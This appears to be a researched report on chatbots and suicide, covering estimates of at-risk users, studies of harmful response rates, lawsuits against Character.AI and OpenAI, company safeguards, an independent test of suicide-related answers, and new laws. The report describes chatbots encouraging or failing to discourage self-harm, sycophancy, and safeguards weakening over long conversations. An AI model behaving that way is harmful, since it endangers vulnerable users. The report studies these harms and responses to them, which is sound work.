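Many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. The company warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in measurement can change the estimate considerably, and that its detection system produces some false positives.

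ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites an OpenAI executive. If the share of users showing these signs has not changed, that would be about 1.8 million people a week.

A much smaller figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the interviewer Tucker Carlson in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still take their own lives. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), he didn't count cases from chat logs. He took 10% of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week, because about 10% of the world uses ChatGPT. Altman added "assuming this is right", and guessed that these people had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide. His calculation doesn't support that guess, since it would also include someone who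 used ChatGPT only for recipes.

Altman's figure is an estimate of the base rate, the number of deaths expected if the chatbot had no effect. A more careful estimate can start from the global suicide rate, which the World Health Organization (WHO) put at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At about 9 per 100,000, the base rate would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million users, or nearly 1,400 a week, and about 108,000 a year among 1.2 billion.

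If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among 800 million users by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, or about 1,080 if it had 1.2 billion users. A list of a few dozen cases cannot show whether such an increase has occurred. Those deaths might all have happened anyway, or they might be the known fraction of a much larger number. National statistics would not show the increase either, because 720 deaths are about 0.1% of the world's suicides.

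The calculation assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the world's average rate, which is unlikely to be exactly right because they differ from the world's population in age, wealth and country. It also treats weekly users as a fixed group, although people start and stop using it. The global rate is uncertain too. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, the estimates for 97 countries, which account for about 61% of suicides, come from models because those countries lack good death records.

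The United States is a useful check because it has better records, far more lawsuits and the most complete list of attributed deaths. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users there in August 2025. At the 2022 American rate of 14.2 suicides per 100,000, about 9,600 of them would die by suicide in a year, and a 1% rise would add 96. Ten American suicides in 2025 are publicly attributed to ChatGPT, about a thousandth of the 9,600 expected.

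Chatbots could also have a large effect on a few people even if their average effect is small. Suppose ChatGPT doubled the risk for a group that would normally account for 1% of its users' suicides and left everyone else unaffected. The overall rate would rise by only 1%, but half of the deaths in that group would be due to ChatGPT. So a family could be right that a chatbot caused a death even if chatbots have almost no effect on the total number of suicides.

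To measure the total effect, researchers would need to link chatbot use to death records and compare similar people who used different products or different versions of the same product. Companies hold the usage data, and none has published such a study.

### Whether harmful responses are becoming rarer

Harmful responses are easier to count than deaths, and OpenAI reports that they have become rarer. It estimates that changes to GPT-5 by October 2025 cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found that it gave 52% fewer undesirable answers. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, 91% of the updated model's answers met the company's standards, up from 77% for the August version. These are OpenAI's own standards and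 measurements, and it did not publish the rate of substandard responses before the 65% reduction.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to work out whether the number of bad responses was growing faster than exposure, the number of conversations in which they could occur. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. Their comparison of 2024 with 2025 had five steps:

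1. They searched two incident databases for a minimum count. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries implied between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all from broad reports such as OpenAI's own statement about suicidal users. After they removed duplicates and broad reports from the OECD's database, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.
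2. They estimated exposure from ChatGPT's user numbers, its market share and the proportion of its users in the United States. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often chatbots responded badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
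4. They compared the two trends. Bad conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.55 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.)
5. They allowed for errors of up to about a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, and ran simulations. The result was "mitigating", meaning rising exposure with falling harm per exposure, with a probability of 58.6%. The probability of "escalating" was 9.8%, and in the remaining 31.6% the trend was too unclear to classify.

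The label "mitigating" is easy to misread, because the estimated number of bad conversations still rose by two-thirds. The study also measures responses, not deaths, and a bad response may have no effect on one user but a fatal effect on another.

The study's estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's data. It assumes that the rate of bad responses stayed at 60% until July 2025, so all of the estimated improvement comes from the company's figures for its newer models. OpenAI got those figures from tests designed to provoke failures, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high. The study also assumes that 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, nearly twice the share in the families' petition. A lower share would reduce both years' totals but not change the trend. The assumption that other companies' chatbots improved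 as much as ChatGPT is harder to defend, particularly for companion apps.

### Suicides that chatbots may have prevented

Chatbots may also save lives. Altman told Carlson that he hears about lives ChatGPT has saved "all day", but he gave no count. If ChatGPT lowered the suicide rate among 800 million users by 1%, about 720 fewer people would die each year. Those people would be even harder to identify than 720 additional people who died, because there would be no death certificates and no grieving families to search the chat logs.

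The most direct evidence that chatbots prevent deaths is a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Three percent, or about 30 people, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) rated the survey as a high concern for bias. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 30 would have recovered without Replika. Most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so even if Replika helped all 30, it would have prevented far fewer than 30 deaths. The students' belief that Replika helped them is the same kind of evidence as a family's belief that a chatbot did harm, since neither the students nor the family can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

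The evidence is somewhat better for chatbots designed for clinical use. In a small randomized trial in hospital emergency departments, one such system, Jaspr Health, helped suicidal patients get more evidence-based care. In another study, a version of GPT-4 adapted to follow an established method of crisis counseling scored well for emotional support, safety and effectiveness. Neither result shows that a chatbot reduced deaths, and neither system resembles the products in the lawsuits. Elbarbary and colleagues conclude that clinical design matters more than the underlying AI, so these results are weak evidence that an ordinary chatbot prevents suicides.

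## How have courts, companies and governments responded?

As of 1 December 2026, no court has decided that a chatbot caused a death. The leading suit against Character.AI ended in a settlement, and the suits against OpenAI have not reached trial. Companies have changed their products, mostly to protect teenagers, and New York and California now have laws on companion chatbots.

### The Garcia ruling

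The most important ruling so far came on 21 May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, go ahead despite the defendants' request to dismiss it. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway did not rule on why Sewell died.

Character.AI had argued that its app was a service, not a product. The distinction matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned design defects, such as missing age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported.

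The company had also argued that its users have a constitutional right to receive what its characters write. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She left the question open and could have returned to it once she had evidence.

Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google supplied Character.AI with computing infrastructure. Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component and for aiding the distribution of a defective product. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

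Eric Goldman, a law professor, disputes most of this reasoning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. The second objection is strong for sycophancy, which consists of what the chatbot writes, but weaker for age checks, which a court can assess without judging any messages. Goldman also thought that the government could not constitutionally require age checks, so an app could not be defective for lacking them. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, which undercuts his argument at least for sexual content.

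AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticized the ruling on free-speech grounds. Character.AI asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the free-speech group FIRE supported the request. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* warns that the ruling could otherwise stand for years without review. Conway refused permission in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

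### Character.AI's settlement and bankruptcy

Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The documents did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve them, Associated Press (2026) reported. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the companies expected to lose or just wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

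On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it was looking for a buyer and had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Investors had valued it at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

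A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, and anyone with an unsettled claim must seek payment alongside its other creditors. This makes Conway's decision about Google more important, because if a model's supplier can be liable for an app built on it, families can sue the supplier when the app's maker runs out of money.

### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the suits against OpenAI are now before one judge in San Francisco, in a coordinated proceeding called JCCP 5431. The judge handles shared preparatory work, such as disputes over evidence, while each family keeps its own suit.

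San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, but Adam Raine's father and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. The order doesn't give their reasons, but delay was probably one of them, because the Raines had sued first and the order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over.

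In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, and warned them against "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Reports up to then give no trial date.

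OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" rather than a product, an argument that Character.AI lost in Florida. Conway's ruling does not bind Schulman, and judges in California have disagreed about similar questions. In 2023 a state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge chose to examine social media platforms feature by feature. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

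OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what third parties publish on them. The law seems unlikely to apply, since ChatGPT composes its own replies. A more serious difficulty for the families is that no programmer wrote the replies they complain about. National Law Review points out that this complicates the usual argument that a manufacturer should have chosen a safer design. The families will probably do better by challenging features around the model, such as its memory or the lack of a cut-off for dangerous conversations, because OpenAI chose those deliberately.

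On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause a federal suit brought by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had made the request because the estate of Soelberg's mother was already suing in state court over the same events. Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

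Seeborg reasoned that ChatGPT might have caused one of the two deaths without causing the other. He added that a duty to warn depends on which risk the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known more about the danger to users than to the people around them (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). His ruling concerns only which courts may hear the dispute, but it means two courts could read the same conversations and reach different conclusions.

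In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit over the shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The claim that it could not have known would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had discussed calling the police.

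### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 on 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still use the app to make videos and stories, and the company said it would introduce age verification. A year earlier it had added reminders that its characters are not real people, notices about long sessions and a more restricted model for minors.

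The ban removes the kind of conversation that Garcia sued over, but also any comfort that teenagers got from it. Someone as attached to a character as Sewell was may take its loss badly, or move to an app with fewer safeguards. The gradual reduction in hours may have made the change easier.

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after Adam Raine's parents sued and launched them on 29 September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can adjust the teenager's settings and receives an alert if the system detects that the teenager may be in acute distress. The Raine family said this was not enough. Linking depends on parents knowing there is something to supervise, and Adam's parents learned what he had been discussing only after his death. An alert may also make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from home.

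In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out an age prediction system that estimates from behavior and account details whether a user is under 18. If so, it applies the teenage protections automatically, without relying on parents. The system will inevitably misjudge some users' ages, leaving some minors unprotected and requiring some adults to give up more personal data to prove their age.

Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would offer them only characters focused on education and creativity. It called these measures interim. The announcement followed a Reuters report on an internal policy document that appeared to allow Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. These protections would not have helped Thongbue Wongbandue or most of the other users who died, since they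 were adults.

Alerting the police could protect adults as well. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI reported users only if it saw a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. Its leaders decided that the shooter's posts did not meet that standard. Canadian ministers summoned the company's executives in February 2026, called the meeting disappointing and threatened to impose rules. OpenAI then said it had strengthened its safeguards and changed its guidelines for notifying the police about violence.

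Deciding when to report suicidal users to the authorities is harder. Joshua Enneking, who died in August 2025, had allegedly asked ChatGPT when it would pass on his conversations, and it told him that this would happen only if he described specific, imminent plans. He then described such plans, and no one intervened. But if OpenAI lowered the threshold and reported just 1% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, it would make 12,000 reports a week. Many would be false alarms, and some users would stop confiding in anyone for fear of a police visit.

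### What independent tests found

The best independent test of these safeguards is *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It compares consumer apps with application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build the models behind those apps into their own products. The March 2026 tests covered versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama.

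The researchers used 30 questions about suicide, which included questions about statistics, requests for support and questions about methods. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each one. The researchers put every question to every model 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API, which produced 30,000 responses. Another AI model then classified whether each response was direct, meaning that it gave specific information or guidance on the question. Its classifications matched those of human raters on 289 of 300 sampled responses.

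| Questions | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |

The apps were much safer than the models alone on the most dangerous questions. Much of the protection apparently comes from what companies add around the model, such as filters and standing instructions. Gemini was an exception, giving direct answers slightly more often overall in its app (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%).

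Claude answered directly most often (78.1%) and Grok least often (64.5%), but these overall rates don't rank the models by safety, because advising a suicidal person to call a crisis line counts as a direct answer and refusing to help them counts as indirect. The API figures are close to a worst case because the researchers gave the models no instructions. Cantor and colleagues expect apps built with custom instructions to fall between the two columns. Even so, a teenager who loses access to a well-known chatbot could end up on a small developer's app with weaker protection.

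The study tested single questions in fresh sessions, with memory switched off where possible. Most of the lawsuits concern weeks or months of conversation, over which safeguards can weaken. The low rate of 4.6% on single questions is therefore good evidence about a first request for dangerous information, but little evidence about someone in Adam Raine's position. It also doesn't confirm the improvements OpenAI reported, because the company measured something different.

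### Laws and official investigations

| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human | The state attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI; have a protocol against harmful content about suicide; keep sexual material from minors; report to the state every year | Injured people, who can sue for damages |
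| Federal GUARD Act | Bill; a Senate committee approved it in April 2026 | Ban AI companions for minors; verify users' ages; disclose that the chatbot is not human | Prosecutors, if companies knowingly give minors access to sexual companions |

California's law helps families more than New York's. New York's fines go to a suicide prevention fund, whereas California lets injured people sue without having to show that a chatbot is a product. They would still have to show that the company's violation caused their injury. The law also came too late to cover most of the known deaths.

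It is doubtful whether either law would have changed much. If ChatGPT was already referring Adam Raine to help, as OpenAI says, a duty to do so would have added little. Jonathan Gavalas would have learned nothing new from a reminder that Gemini was an AI. Neither law's main requirements directly address sycophancy or safeguards that weaken over time.

The GUARD Act would go much further by banning AI companions for minors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously to send it to the full Senate, the last step reported. To keep minors out, companies would have to check adults' ages as well, which could tie very private conversations to a person's identity. The ban would also face a free-speech challenge, whose outcome would depend on the question Conway left open, whether chatbot output is protected speech.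 If it is, Congress will find it much harder to ban companions for minors than to require warnings.

Federal regulators have so far mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Alphabet, Meta, Snap, Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI how they test companion chatbots and protect children. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, not just deaths.

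Florida's attorney general began investigating ChatGPT's role in the Florida State University shooting in April 2026, and the state sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was not. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite the company's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, safety measures that are easy to get around, and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

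This approach avoids the hardest part of a wrongful death suit, which is proving that a product killed a particular person. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers usually has to prove instead that the company's claims were misleading. OpenAI can argue that general assurances of safety are too vague to be false, so the states will do best by challenging specific claims, such as the age ratings.

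The European Union and Australia also have binding rules. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers both general-purpose and companion chatbots, but a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the likely harm. Australia's industry codes, which have covered companion chatbots since March 2026, are narrower and easier to enforce. They require companies to keep sexual material and content that encourages self-harm away from minors, and a regulator can check compliance by opening an account as a child.
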